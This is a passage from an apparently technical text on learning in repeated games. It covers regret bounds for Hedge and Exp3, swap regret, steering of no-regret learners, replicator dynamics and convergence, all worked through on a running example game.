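A rule that doesn't randomise, such as fictitious play with an exact best response, cannot guarantee low regret. An opponent who predicts every choice can hold the player's total payoff to 0 over 500 rounds, while playing one of the two actions every round would have earned at least 250.

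Hartline also gives a proof that shows how randomness limits regret. A player who could see the current round's payoffs and then pick the leader (the action with the highest total including that round) would have no regret. A real player has to choose before seeing those payoffs, which matters only if they change the leader. Adding a random head start to each action's total makes such changes rare. Always playing the leader under these adjusted totals gives a regret of at most 2√(T(1 + ln K)), or 58 in game 37. Hedge is the same procedure with a different distribution of head starts, which is another form of the derivation of the logit rule from random shocks.

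### Dividing by the probability

A player with payoff-only feedback cannot calculate the Hedge totals, so Exp3 estimates them with the division by probability that also counters lock-in. If the player took action k, the estimated payoff of k is x(k)/p(k), and the estimate for every other action is 0. The estimate for k is right on average:

p(k)·[x(k)/p(k)] + (1 − p(k))·0 = x(k)

If player 1 in game 37 plays B with probability 0.2 and B would win, the estimate of B's payoff is 5 one time in five and 0 otherwise, so it averages 1. The average of its square is x(k)²/p(k), where x(k) is the payoff of action k and p(k) is the probability of playing it. This is 5 here and would be 100 if player 1 played B only 1 per cent of the time.

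This variability changes the proof. The estimates can be far above 1, so Hoeffding's lemma no longer applies. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi (2012), in *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems*, use the inequality exp(−z) ≤ 1 − z + z²/2 instead. It holds only when z is not negative, so they count losses, meaning 1 minus the payoff, and lower an action's weight by its estimated loss. In place of η²/8, each round now adds

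(η²/2)·Σ p(k)·(estimated loss of k)²

On average, the squared estimate is the true loss squared divided by p(k), and the p(k) in front cancels the division. An action that the player rarely takes has a wildly variable estimate, but it also has little influence on the player's payoff. What remains is the sum of K squared losses, each at most 1, so

regret ≤ ln K/η + ηKT/2

With K actions and T rounds, the regret bound is smallest when the step size is √(2 ln K/(TK)), which gives a bound of √(2TK ln K). For two actions and 500 rounds, the step size is about 0.037 and the bound is about 37.

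Counting losses also guards against lock-in, because taking an action then never raises its score. The original version of Exp3 instead gave every action a minimum probability.

Hartline's proof for a version with a minimum probability is easier but gives a much weaker bound, about 211 for the same game. A more careful analysis that he cites gives 69. The procedures are very similar, so most of the difference comes from the proofs rather than from how the learners would perform.

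The figure of 37 is also an average over the player's random choices, and it applies to an opponent who doesn't react to them. Regret in a single session can be far higher because the estimates vary widely. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi analyse a variant called Exp3.P, which adds a small bonus to every estimate and keeps a minimum probability. Its bound on expected regret holds even if the opponent reacts, but the bound for game 37 is about 174 out of 500.

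### The price of seeing less

| Number of actions, 500 rounds | Hedge, full feedback | Exp3, payoff-only feedback |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 13 | 37 |
| 10 | 24 | 152 |
| 100 | 34 | 679 |

With full feedback, the regret bound hardly grows with the number of actions, because each round shows the payoff of every action. Payoff-only feedback shows just the chosen action's payoff, and at 100 actions the Exp3 bound is larger than the number of rounds, so it guarantees nothing. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi prove that no payoff-only rule can guarantee regret below √(TK)/20 over T rounds with K actions. The constant is small, but any guarantee must still grow with the square root of the number of actions.

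Even a regret bound of 37 is weak in game 37. If player 2 plays A half the time, a player 1 who picks at random loses 0.08 a round compared with always playing B, or 40 over 500 rounds. These guarantees cover the worst case and become strong only in long games, because halving the bound per round takes four times as many rounds.

### Swap regret and regret matching

Swap regret measures how much more a player could have earned by choosing a separate replacement for each action it played, rather than one action for every round. In the earlier three-round example, player 1 chose A, B, A while player 2 chose A, A, B. Playing B instead of A in rounds 1 and 3 would have earned player 1 0.32 more, and playing A instead of B in round 2 would have earned 0.07 more. Swap regret is therefore 0.39, while ordinary regret is 0.32.

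With two actions, swap regret is at most the regret for not always playing A plus the regret for not always playing B. So in this case, as Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019) point out in *Strategizing against No-regret Learners*, any no-regret rule is also a no-swap-regret rule. With three or more actions, a player can have no ordinary regret but a lot of swap regret.

Hartline describes a construction by Avrim Blum and Yishay Mansour that turns any no-regret rule into a no-swap-regret rule. The player runs one copy of the rule for each action. The copy for action A recommends probabilities for what to play in the rounds when the player takes A. The player then chooses probabilities such that picking a copy with those probabilities and following its recommendation gives the same probabilities again. Each copy receives the round's payoffs multiplied by the probability of its own action. If every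 copy has low regret, replacing one action with another would not have helped the player much.

Hart and Mas-Colell's procedure needs less machinery and only the player's own payoffs. Hart and Mas-Colell, in *A Reinforcement Procedure Leading to Correlated Equilibrium*, published in 2001, call it modified regret matching. The player doesn't know its payoff table, how many opponents it has or what they do. Suppose it took action j in the last round. For every other action k, it estimates how much better k would have done in the rounds when it took j:

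R(j, k) = (1/t)·[Σ (p(j)/p(k))·payoff, over rounds with k − Σ payoff, over rounds with j]

Here t is the number of rounds so far, and p(j) and p(k) are the player's probabilities of taking j and k in each round. The ratio p(j)/p(k) corrects for how often the player takes k, as the division in Exp3 does. The player takes k with probability p(k), so on average a round contributes p(j) times the payoff of k, which is what k would have yielded in place of j.

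If R(j, k) is negative, the player counts it as zero. It then switches from j to k with probability

(1 − δ)·min(R(j, k)/μ, 1/(K − 1)) + δ/K

and otherwise repeats j. The constant μ is large enough to keep switching slow, and the exploration rate δ shrinks over time.

For example, suppose player 1 chose A with probability 0.25 in each of four rounds. It took A once and won, and took B three times, including the last round, and won twice. The win with A counts as 0.75/0.25 = 3, so R(B, A) = (3 − 2)/4 = 0.25. With μ = 5 and δ = 0.05, player 1 switches to A with probability 0.07. This learner usually repeats its last action, unlike Hedge, which draws its action each round regardless of the previous one.

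If every player follows Hart and Mas-Colell's procedure, the empirical distribution of play approaches the set of correlated equilibria, which is smaller than the set of coarse correlated equilibria. Hart and Mas-Colell describe it as a reinforcement or stimulus-response procedure. Like the psychologists' rules, it learns only from past payoffs, but unlike them it needs a record of the probabilities behind each choice. The result holds in the limit and doesn't show how close play gets after 500 rounds.

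### What everyone's low regret implies

Suppose player 1's regret per round is at most r₁ and player 2's is at most r₂. Whatever player 2's frequencies are, player 1 has an action that wins at least 83.5 per cent of the time against them, so player 1 wins at least 0.835 − r₁ of the rounds. By the same argument for player 2, player 1 wins at most 0.835 + r₂. If both players use Hedge for 500 rounds, r₁ and r₂ are both 0.026, and player 1's expected win rate is between 81 and 86 per cent.

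The frequencies are much less certain. Player 1's best reply to player 2's average play can earn at most 0.835 + r₁ + r₂, or 0.888, so player 2 could play A between 32 and 99 per cent of the time. Player 1 could play A between 0 and 35 per cent of the time. The averages of the nine pairs in the experiment, 30 per cent for player 1 and 52 per cent for player 2, fall inside these ranges. After 50,000 rounds the ranges would narrow to 14 to 23 per cent for player 1 and 80 to 86 per cent for player 2.

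Low-regret guarantees concern averages over the whole game. *A Controllability Perspective on Steering Follow-the-Regularized-Leader Learners in Games* (2026) points out that average play can settle while the players' strategies keep changing from one round to the next.

### Where the descriptive rules fall short

Cumulative reinforcement with the logit rule is Exp3 without the division by probability and without the switch to losses. On average it adds p(k)·x(k) to the score of action k instead of x(k), so actions that the player already takes often gain the most, and the learner can lock in to a worse action. When A always gives a reward of 0.9 and B always gives 0.6, enough of these learners stay on B to keep their average regret at or above 0.05 per round at λ = 1 and 0.14 at λ = 5, however long the game lasts.

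Roth and Erev's proportional rule doesn't lock in, but it can be extremely slow to recover when payoffs change. Suppose A pays 1 and B pays 0 for the first 167 of 500 rounds, and then the payoffs swap. A player whose scores both start at 1 enters round 168 with a score of about 163 for A and 1 for B. The player then picks B with a probability below 1%, and each win with B raises that probability only slightly. The player wins about six times in the remaining 333 rounds and earns about 168 in total, while always playing B would have earned 333. Making the game ten times as long doesn't help, because A's score is then ten times as high at the swap, and the player still wins only about six times afterward.

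On the same payoffs, a Hedge player with a step of 0.105 has a regret of about 7. It also responds slowly. It keeps choosing A, earning almost nothing, for another 167 rounds until B makes up its deficit. But always playing B would have earned nothing in the first 167 rounds, so the two losses cancel.

A player who always explores at the same rate keeps losing payoff to exploration. With ε = 0.1 and payoffs of 0.9 and 0.6, exploration reduces the player's total payoff by 7.5 over 500 rounds and by 75 over 5,000. The other 90 per cent of the player's choices are predictable, so an opponent who gives the leading action a payoff of 0 and the other a payoff of 1 holds the player to 0.05 a round, while one of the two actions averages at least 0.5. The rules with guarantees explore less when the game is longer. Hartline's version of Exp3 uses an exploration rate of 0.14 for 500 rounds and 0.065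 for 5,000.

Stochastic fictitious play with a fixed λ comes closest to a guarantee, because it is Hedge with a step of λ/t. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi's proof for Exp3 covers steps that shrink over time, and the same argument with full feedback gives

regret ≤ ln K/η(T) + (1/8)·Σ η(t)

where η(t) is the step in round t. With η(t) = λ/t, this is about T·ln K/λ plus a term that grows only with the logarithm of T. Regret per round is therefore at most about ln K/λ, which for two actions is 0.14 at λ = 5 and 0.09 at λ = 8. It never disappears, because the noise in the player's choices never does.

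A logit rule on average payoffs with a fixed λ shrinks its step too fast for low regret. The best step for Hedge is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of rounds, so the implied sensitivity to average payoffs has to grow. At the end of 500 rounds, a tuned Hedge player responds to average payoffs as if λ were 53. Erev and colleagues estimated a much lower value, 8, for their averaging rule, which learns only from realised payoffs. If people follow a logit rule on averages at all, they follow it with far more noise than a low-regret player would.

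Players who forget the past have the same permanent loss. Abdelraouf and Shamma (2026) note in *Can a Learner Regret Using a No–Regret Algorithm?* that a continuous-time version of the logit rule with exponential forgetting does not keep regret below a fixed number forever, a property called finite regret. The version without forgetting has finite regret.

| Rule | Feedback | Guarantee | Regret with 2 actions and 500 rounds |
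|---|---|---|---|
| Hedge, tuned step | Full | At most √(T ln K/2) | At most 13 |
| Exp3, tuned step | Payoff-only | At most √(2TK ln K) on average | At most 37 |
| Exp3.P | Payoff-only | At most 5.15√(TK ln K) + √(TK/ln K) on average, even if the opponent reacts | At most 174 |
| Modified regret matching | Payoff-only | Play approaches correlated equilibria if all players use it | No figure |
| Logit rule on average payoffs, fixed λ | Full | About ln K/λ per round, which doesn't vanish | At most 74 at λ = 5 |
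| Fictitious play with best response | Full | None | 250 or more at worst |
| Best action so far, with ε = 0.1 | Full | None | 225 or more at worst |
| Roth and Erev's proportional rule | Payoff-only | None | About 165 when payoffs swap after 167 rounds |
| Cumulative reinforcement with logit rule | Payoff-only | None | 150 if stuck on 0.6 instead of 0.9 |

### Low regret and high payoffs

A guarantee of low regret doesn't determine how much a player earns. Abdelraouf and Shamma compare continuous-time learners on sinusoidal payoffs. When one action's payoff is sin t and the other's is always 0.5, the replicator dynamics (Hedge in continuous time) earns more than three rules without finite regret, which average between 0.37 and 0.47.

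When the actions' payoffs are sin t and −sin t, the order reverses. The replicator learner averages exactly zero, and the three other rules earn more. The replicator learner scores each action by its total payoff so far, so its preferences are the same shortly before the end of a cycle as shortly after the start, when the payoffs are reversed, and its gains and losses cancel. Always playing either action would also average zero, so the replicator learner has negligible regret, but a learner who reacts to current payoffs does better.

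The standard replicator dynamics and an anticipatory version, in which the player also responds to whether payoffs are rising or falling, are both no-regret rules. Abdelraouf and Shamma prove that the anticipatory version never does worse than the standard one in the long run, whatever the payoffs.

### Steering a learner

No-regret learners treat their opponents' play as if their own actions did not affect it. An opponent who knows this can choose actions to influence the learner's later play. This forward-looking opponent is usually called the optimizer, and the other player the learner.

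The natural benchmark is a Stackelberg game, in which the optimizer first commits publicly to a mixed strategy and the learner then plays a best response. The optimizer's payoff from the best commitment, called the Stackelberg value, is never lower than its payoff in a Nash equilibrium and is often higher.

Deng and colleagues proved that, under mild conditions on the game, an optimizer who knows the learner's payoffs can get arbitrarily close to the Stackelberg value per round against any no-regret learner. The optimizer plays the best commitment in every round, adjusted slightly so that the learner's best response is strictly better than its other actions. Any other action then adds to the learner's regret, so a no-regret learner can choose one in only a vanishing share of rounds. The result does not extend to several learners. *Playing against no-regret players* (2022) gives an example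 with two learners in which the optimizer earns less than the Stackelberg value.

In constant-sum games this value equals the equilibrium payoff, and the optimizer can exceed it by no more than the learner's regret. In game 37, player 2 wins about 82 of 500 rounds at equilibrium and can expect to win at most about 96 against a Hedge player 1. *The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners* (Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, 2026) shows how an optimizer in zero-sum games can earn a surplus above the value of the game. Part of the surplus comes from the time the learner takes to abandon poor actions and grows like 1/η. Another part comes from the learner's delayed response to changing play and grows like ηT. These match the two terms in the bound for Hedge. In game 37 only the delayed response can help player 2, because neither of player 1's actions is a poor reply to player 2's equilibrium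 strategy.

In other games the optimizer can do much better, if the learner has at least three actions and uses a mean-based rule. A mean-based rule rarely plays an action whose average past payoff is clearly below the best. Hedge and common variants of Exp3 are mean-based. Deng and colleagues use a game like this one, in which each cell holds the optimizer's payoff and then the learner's:

| | Left | Middle | Right |
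|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 0, 0.1 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| **Bottom** | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The optimizer would like to play Bottom while the learner plays Right. It can't achieve this by committing to a strategy, because the learner prefers Middle whenever the optimizer plays Bottom more than half the time. The Stackelberg value is 0.

Suppose the optimizer plays Top for 250 rounds and then Bottom for 250, and the learner always takes the action with the highest total payoff so far. In the first half, Left's total rises to 25 while Middle's falls to −250. After the change, Left's total falls by 1 a round and reaches 0 after 25 rounds. Right, whose total is always 0, then leads until the end, because Middle needs all 250 rounds to get back to 0. The optimizer earns 2 in each of those last 225 rounds, or 450 in total. A Hedge learner with a step size of 0.13 shifts more gradually, but the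 optimizer still earns about 325 against it.

The learner who follows the highest total earns 0 and has no regret, since no single action would have earned more than 0 over the 500 rounds. Its swap regret is 225, because Middle would have earned 1 in every round when the learner played Right. A learner who keeps a separate record for those rounds would notice almost at once that Middle does better in them.

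In the long run, an optimizer cannot average more than its Stackelberg value per round against a no-swap-regret learner. Deng and colleagues prove this by grouping the rounds by the learner's action. In each group, that action must be close to a best response to the optimizer's average play, so the optimizer earns at most about its Stackelberg value. The same limit holds against any no-regret learner with two actions. Hartline adds that this limit can be very slow to take effect. Suppose the learner loses only 0.01 a round by choosing the action the optimizer wants, and the optimizer gains 1. A learner with a swap regret of 0.005 a round may then choose that action half the time, which gives the optimizer 0.5 a round in a game whose Stackelberg value is 0.

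Finding the best schedule is much harder than finding one that works. Against a mean-based learner, the optimizer controls the gaps between the learner's totals, and Deng and colleagues left open how to solve that control problem. Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis show that, unless P = NP, no fast algorithm can always come within a small fixed loss per round of the best schedule. The result holds for a broad class of mean-based learners, including Hedge, even if the optimizer can randomise. Their proof takes a hard network problem, finding a large set of points with no two connected, and encodes it as a game in which the optimizer must prepare each point before it can gain from it. In practice, a learner is therefore more likely to face a good schedule than the best one.

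### Steering without knowing the learner's payoffs

An optimizer who knows its own payoffs also knows the learner's in a constant-sum game, but usually not in other games, and this protects the learner. *Learning to Steer Learners in Games* (Zhang, Ma and Mazumdar, 2025) constructs two games in which the optimizer has the same payoffs but the learner has different ones. Whatever the optimizer does, some no-regret learner keeps the optimizer's payoff below the Stackelberg value by a fixed amount per round in one of the two games. No-regret learners can behave in many ways, and some hide which game they are playing without incurring much regret.

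The protection weakens if the optimizer knows something about how the learner updates. Zhang and colleagues give two cases. In one, the learner has two actions and moves toward higher payoffs in every round. In the other, the optimizer knows the learner's updating formula and step size. In both, the optimizer can estimate the learner's payoffs from its reactions, then commit to a strategy slightly inside the region where the learner's best response is the action the optimizer wants. The margin keeps small estimation errors from changing that response. If estimation takes a vanishing share of the rounds, the optimizer earns the Stackelberg value in the long run.

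Mean-based learners are hard to experiment on because they respond to the whole history of play. Suppose player 2 in game 37 has played A in half of the first 250 rounds and wants to see how player 1 responds to an average of 85 per cent. Player 2 would have to play A in each of the next 583 rounds to reach that average. Ananthakrishnan, Dagan and Yang (2025), in *Learning Local Stackelberg Equilibria from Repeated Interactions with a Learning Agent*, cite a proof that the number of rounds needed to approximate the Stackelberg value against such learners can grow exponentially with the size of the game.

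Their own method instead looks for a local optimum, a strategy that no small change would improve much. The optimizer shifts its average play by small amounts, watches how the learner responds, and moves towards higher payoffs. Under some assumptions that rule out contrived games, the number of rounds needed grows only polynomially with the size of the game. It still grows exponentially with the precision required, which the researchers prove is unavoidable. A local optimum can give a much lower payoff than the Stackelberg value, although the payoffs are equal in security games, where a defender allocates guards and an attacker picks a target.

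### Regret when opponents react

Steering exploits the learner's tendency to treat the opponent's play as fixed. This tendency can also hurt a learner whose opponent isn't trying to exploit it. *Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games* (Liu, Ozdaglar and colleagues, 2026) uses a prisoner's dilemma in which two cooperators earn 0.6 each and two defectors earn 0.2 each. The opponent plays tit-for-tat, cooperating first and then copying the learner's previous action.

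Against this opponent, a player who always cooperates earns 0.6 a round. But if the opponent's cooperation is held fixed, defecting would have earned more in every round, so the player's regret grows without limit. A player who nearly always defects has almost no regret but earns about 0.2 a round, so keeping ordinary regret low means giving up about two thirds of the payoff.

Policy regret instead compares a player's earnings with what a fixed action would have earned if the opponent had reacted to it. Against tit-for-tat, always cooperating has no policy regret, while always defecting has about 0.4 a round. Arora, Dinitz and colleagues (2018) prove in *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* that in some environments a player cannot keep both policy regret and ordinary regret low.

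They also find that the conflict disappears if both players use stable no-regret rules, such as Hedge and Exp3. A rule is stable if a change in the opponent's last few actions hardly affects the player's probabilities, so each player can ignore the other's reaction. However, the result covers only reactions to the last m actions, where m must be much smaller than √T (about 22 in a game of 500 rounds). In the steering example, the optimizer prepared for 250 rounds, so this stability would not have protected the learner.

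Policy regret still compares the player only with fixed actions. Liu and colleagues propose a stronger measure, repeated policy regret, which also compares the player with strategies that respond to the history of play, such as tit-for-tat. No algorithm can keep this regret low without further conditions. The alternative strategies must not change too often, and both they and the opponents' strategies must depend less on an event the longer ago it happened. Otherwise a single early choice could change the rest of the game, and the player could never find out what another choice would have led to.

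Liu and colleagues give algorithms that keep repeated policy regret low under additional conditions, for example that opponents change their strategies slowly. In their experiments with games such as the stag hunt, minimising the new measures led to more cooperation and higher payoffs. Low repeated policy regret allows cooperation but does not guarantee it. Two players who always play tit-for-tat have no such regret and earn 0.6 each, but two players who always defect also have none, because no other strategy would earn more against an opponent who never cooperates.

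## Where play goes when everyone learns this way

Low regret limits the averages over a long game, but it doesn't guarantee that the players' probabilities of choosing each action ever settle. When all players learn at once, each one's payoffs shift as the others change, and the same rule can lead to steady play in one game and endless cycles in another. The replicator dynamics, an equation from evolutionary biology, describes the average path for many of these rules when each round changes behaviour only slightly.

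### From Cross's rule to the replicator equation

Suppose a player uses Cross's rule with step a, and let E(k) be the expected payoff of action k against the opponent's current probabilities. With probability p(k) the player takes k, and p(k) then rises by a·E(k)·(1 − p(k)) on average. With probability p(j) the player takes another action j, and p(k) then falls by a·E(j)·p(k) on average. Together:

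expected change in p(k) = a·p(k)·E(k)·(1 − p(k)) − a·p(k)·Σ p(j)·E(j)

The sum covers every action except k. Multiplying out the first term produces −a·p(k)·p(k)·E(k), which is exactly what the sum lacks. With M as the player's average payoff over all its actions, the whole expression becomes

expected change in p(k) = a·p(k)·(E(k) − M)

Börgers and Sarin proved that as the step shrinks, and the number of rounds grows to match, the path of play approaches the solution of the replicator equation:

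dp(k)/dt = p(k)·(E(k) − M)

One unit of time here is 1/a rounds. Biologists read p(k) as the share of type k in a population, and E(k) as that type's reproductive success.

If both players in game 37 start with equal probabilities of A and B, both drift towards B at first. Player 1 expects 0.71 from A and 0.79 on average, so its probability of A changes by a × 0.5 × (0.71 − 0.79) = −0.04a per round, where a is the step size. This matches the fall of 0.004 found earlier for a step of 0.1. Player 2 expects 0.145 from A and 0.275 from B, an average of 0.21, so its probability of A changes by a × 0.5 × (0.145 − 0.21) = −0.0325a per round.

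The change in player 1's probability in a single round has a standard deviation of about 0.44a, eleven times the drift. Random changes partly cancel over time while the drift accumulates, so the drift matches them after about 120 rounds. By then, with a step of 0.1, the probability could have wandered across most of its range. With a step of 0.001, it has moved by only about 0.005, so chance averages out long before behaviour changes much. Bloembergen, Tuyls and colleagues (2015), in *Evolutionary Dynamics of Multi-Agent Learning*, simulated pairs of Cross learners with a step of 0.001 in three small games, and the paths followed the replicator equation closely.

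The result holds only if the rule meets certain conditions. Börgers and Sarin found that when it doesn't, the limit combines the replicator equation with a second effect, probability matching. In the guessing task, the learner ends up guessing the frequent event 70 per cent of the time because of probability matching, whereas the replicator equation alone would lead it to guess that event every time.

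### Reinforcement and fictitious play under one equation

Roth and Erev's basic model follows the same equation with a shrinking step. A payoff x moves the probabilities by the fraction x/(S + x), where S is the total of the scores. Once S is large, this fraction is close to x/S, so the expected change in p(k) is roughly (1/S)·p(k)·(E(k) − M).

Stochastic fictitious play, which applies the logit rule to average payoffs, contains the same term. With two actions, the log odds of A, ln(p/(1 − p)), equal λ times the gap between the two averages. In round t, the new observation moves each average 1/t of the way towards the current payoff, so

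change in log odds = (1/t)·(λ × current payoff gap − log odds)

Multiplying by p(1 − p) converts a small change in log odds into a change in p:

change in p = (λ/t)·p(1 − p)·(current payoff gap) − (1/t)·p(1 − p)·(log odds)

The first term is the replicator equation for two actions. The second pulls the player back towards equal probabilities, more strongly the further away the player is. Spillover has a similar effect in Roth and Erev's model.

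*Two Competing Models of How People Learn in Games* (Hopkins, 2002) shows that the expected motion of stochastic fictitious play and that of reinforcement learning with experimentation are both perturbed versions of the replicator dynamics, so in many games the two rules end up in the same place. Hopkins also found that if a mixed equilibrium is locally stable under stochastic fictitious play, it is locally stable under perturbed reinforcement learning. The main observable difference is that fictitious play is faster.

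In game 37, fictitious play with λ = 5 moves faster than Roth and Erev's model. After 100 rounds, its replicator term has a coefficient of 5/100 = 0.05. In Roth and Erev's model, if player 1's propensities total 10 at the start, they total about 90 by then, so the coefficient is 1/90, or about 0.011. Player 2 wins less often and has a smaller total, so player 2's coefficient is about 0.035.

The averaging rule also fits the scheme. Bloembergen and colleagues give an equation for Q-learning with logit choice that has the same two parts, a replicator term for exploitation and an entropy term for exploration, and it comes to rest at a logit equilibrium. However, the derivation assumes that the player updates all actions at once, but an ordinary Q-learner updates only the action it took. Dividing the step by the probability of the chosen action removes this discrepancy. With that correction and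 a slowly growing λ, play provably comes close to a Nash equilibrium in any two-player, two-action game.

### Zero-sum games

Without the pull towards equal probabilities, learners in game 37 never settle. With p and q as the probabilities that players 1 and 2 play A, the replicator equation becomes

dp/dt = p(1 − p)·(0.46q − 0.39)

dq/dt = q(1 − q)·(0.10 − 0.46p)

Along any solution, one quantity stays constant:

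0.10·ln p + 0.36·ln(1 − p) + 0.39·ln q + 0.07·ln(1 − q)

This quantity is largest at the equilibrium, (0.22, 0.85). It stays constant along each path, so a path that starts anywhere else circles the equilibrium without reaching it. Starting from equal probabilities, player 1's probability of playing A first falls to 0.013. Player 2's dips to 0.40, then climbs to 0.996 because player 1 now nearly always plays B. Only then does A become worthwhile for player 1, whose probability of playing it rises to 0.67 before the loop begins again. With a step of 0.1, the loop takes about 1,300 rounds, so an experiment of 500 rounds would end little more than a third of the way through.

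The averages of p and q over a loop equal their equilibrium values. Player 1's log odds change at the rate 0.46q − 0.39 and return to their starting value after a full loop, so this rate must average zero. The average of q is therefore 0.39/0.46 ≈ 0.85. The same argument for player 2 gives an average p of 0.22.

Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2017) proved in *Cycles in Adversarial Regularized Learning* that this pattern is general. When learners in a zero-sum game with a fully mixed equilibrium maximise total payoff minus a penalty, play from almost any starting point returns arbitrarily close to where it began, infinitely often. Players may use different penalties, and the cycling persists in networks of players who compete in pairs. Play can converge only if the game has a single equilibrium and it is in pure strategies. The cycling occurs even though the total regret of these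 continuous-time learners stays bounded.

When play happens in discrete rounds, Hedge moves in straight steps through the space of scores. A straight step along a closed curve ends a little outside it, so with a fixed step size the loops widen, slowly if the step is small.

Random shocks push play outward too. *The Impact of Uncertainty on Regularized Learning in Games* (Cauvin, Legacci and Mertikopoulos, 2025) adds noise to the payoffs that enter the scores. In every game, and at any level of noise, each player comes arbitrarily close to some pure strategy in finite time. The scores accumulate shocks along with payoffs, so the gaps between them can become large, and a logit learner with a large gap almost always plays one action. The player may later leave that strategy, but it keeps returning close to a pure strategy. Play can therefore converge only to a pure equilibrium, and game 37 has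 none. In zero-sum games with a fully mixed equilibrium, the paths drift towards the edge. On average, they leave any region of well-mixed strategies in finite time and take infinitely long to return.

The noise in this model acts on scores that never fade. If learners instead forget past payoffs, or score each action by its average payoff, their choices are also pulled back towards equal probabilities. In game 37, this pull turns the loops into an inward spiral towards the logit equilibrium.

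### How fast actual play can converge

For some purposes, the average strategy is not good enough. A program that stores its strategy in a neural network cannot easily average thousands of its earlier versions, and opponents can exploit a player whose current strategy is lopsided even if its average strategy is balanced. Computer scientists therefore study last-iterate convergence, in which the players' current probabilities of choosing each action approach an equilibrium.

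They measure the distance by the exploitability gap, the sum of what each player could gain by switching to a best response to the other's current play. In game 37, across the nine pairs, player 1 played A 30 per cent of the time on average and player 2 did so 52 per cent of the time. Against those frequencies, player 1 could win 86.8 per cent of rounds with its best reply, and player 2 could hold player 1 to 80.3 per cent with its own, so the gap is the difference, 0.065.

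With full feedback and no noise, a small change to the standard rules makes players' current strategies converge quickly to equilibrium in zero-sum games. The changed rules, called optimistic, treat the latest payoffs as a forecast of the next ones, which damps the cycling. Convergence is much harder when each player sees only its own payoffs. In *The Harder Path*, Fiegel, Menard and colleagues (2025) proved that such players, learning independently, cannot guarantee that the gap between their current strategies and equilibrium shrinks faster than T^(−1/4) over T rounds. For their average strategies, the gap can shrink at a rate of T^(−1/2). Cutting the gap to a tenth takes 10,000 times as many rounds at the first rate and 100 times as many at the second.

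The proof uses two two-action games that differ by a small amount ε. Player 2's equilibrium strategy is an even split in both games, while player 1's depends on the game. If player 2 plays its first action with probability ½ + δ, the chance that player 1 loses with its own first action is ½ + δ/3 − 2δε in one game and ½ + δ/3 + 2δε in the other. At δ = 0 the two games look identical to player 1. Otherwise the chances differ by 4δε, and telling them apart takes a number of rounds proportional to 1/(δε)². Player 2 must also converge, so δ has to shrink too. When δ and ε are both of size g, player 1 needs about 1/g⁴ rounds, so after T rounds g can't be smaller than about T^(−1/4). If δ could stay large, T rounds would be enough to detect an ε of about T^(−1/2).

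The same obstacle exists in game 37 as player 2 approaches its equilibrium strategy. A player who also sees the opponent's actions can estimate each cell of the payoff table separately, which removes the obstacle and returns the rate to nearly T^(−1/2).

The bound depends on how one averages the gap over random outcomes. It is T^(−1/4) for the root mean square and T^(−1/3) for the ordinary average. Fiegel and colleagues also give two methods that match these bounds up to logarithmic factors. In the first, the players share a random number at the start that determines when they both explore. In exploration rounds they run an ordinary regret-minimising algorithm, which may stray far from equilibrium and so gathers information quickly. In all other rounds they play the current average of that algorithm's strategies. The second method adds a strong penalty to Exp3 and needs no averaging, but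 the players must know the length of the game in advance.

Maiti, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Uncoupled Learning Dynamics with Õ(T^{-1/4}) Last-Iterate Convergence in Bilinear Saddle-Point Problems*, give a learning rule for players who choose from a continuous range of strategies. With high probability in a single run, the gap from equilibrium after T rounds shrinks as T^(−1/4). Each player divides the rounds into phases. In half the rounds of a phase it plays its running average, and in the other half it plays the same strategy tilted slightly towards a random alternative. The difference between the two payoffs measures how good the alternative is, and the tilt is too small to take play far from equilibrium. Phase t lasts about t³ rounds, so the first t phases take about t⁴/4 rounds. The gap after those phases is of order 1/t, which gives the T^(−1/4) rate.

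This neither contradicts nor confirms the lower bound, because players in this model observe the payoff of their mixed strategy instead of the payoff of one randomly drawn action. When players observe the payoff of a drawn action, earlier methods converged with high probability at a rate of T^(−1/8), and later ones at T^(−1/5). None of these rates describes a short game. The constant in Fiegel and colleagues' lower bound is 1/236, so after 500 rounds the bound rules out only gaps below about 0.001.

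### Games in which play settles

In a potential game, a single function, the potential, rises whenever a player changes its action to its own advantage. Traffic is the standard example. Suppose many drivers choose between two roads each morning. If a share x takes the slow road, the trip takes 0.7x hours on that road and 0.3(1 − x) hours on the fast one. The two times are equal, at 0.21 hours, when x = 0.3.

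Under the replicator equation, the potential rises at a rate equal to the variance of payoffs across the drivers. For the two roads, the variance is x(1 − x)·(x − 0.3)², which is positive until the trips take equally long. The drivers therefore approach the equilibrium from any starting share other than 0 or 1, and they cannot cycle, because the potential would have to fall for them to return to an earlier share.

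Play also settles when one of a player's actions is worse than another whatever the opponents do. With fixed payoffs of 0.9 and 0.6, the probability of the worse action shrank toward zero under the logit rule and reached zero under the quadratic penalty. Mertikopoulos and Sandholm show that every rule in their family also eliminates such dominated actions in games, so learners using these rules in a prisoner's dilemma end up defecting.

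Play also settles in coordination games, but where it settles depends on the starting point. In Bloembergen and colleagues' stag hunt, two players who both hunt stag get 4 each, a player who hunts stag alone gets 1, and a player who hunts hare always gets 3. Hunting stag is therefore better only if the other player does so with a probability above 2/3. If both learners start with a probability of hunting stag above 2/3, they end up hunting stag, and if both start below it, they end up hunting hare. If player 1 starts at one half, player 2 has to start above about 0.81 for both to end up hunting stag. Otherwise, player 2's probability falls below 2/3 before player 1's rises above it.

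Lenient learners avoid some of this. They try an action several times and learn only from the best payoff, because a partner's early mistakes are poor evidence of how good the action is. With two tries, hunting the stag has an expected score of 4 − 3(1 − q)² against a partner who hunts it with probability q, which exceeds 3 once q is above 0.42. Two lenient learners who each start with a one-half probability of hunting the stag therefore learn to hunt it, while ordinary learners with the same start do not. This optimism would lower their payoffs if their partners were failing to cooperate on purpose.

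### Large steps and chaos

Even in the traffic game, play may not converge if drivers adjust in large steps. In *On the Discrete-Time Origins of the Replicator Dynamics*, Falniowski and Mertikopoulos compare three rules that all reduce to the replicator equation when steps are small: a biological model of reproduction, imitation of more successful players, and Hedge. In congestion games with two actions, the biological model converges at any step size. Imitation may converge, become unstable or turn chaotic, depending on where the equilibrium lies. Hedge always becomes unstable once the step is large enough, and it turns chaotic unless the two actions are equally good at relieving congestion.

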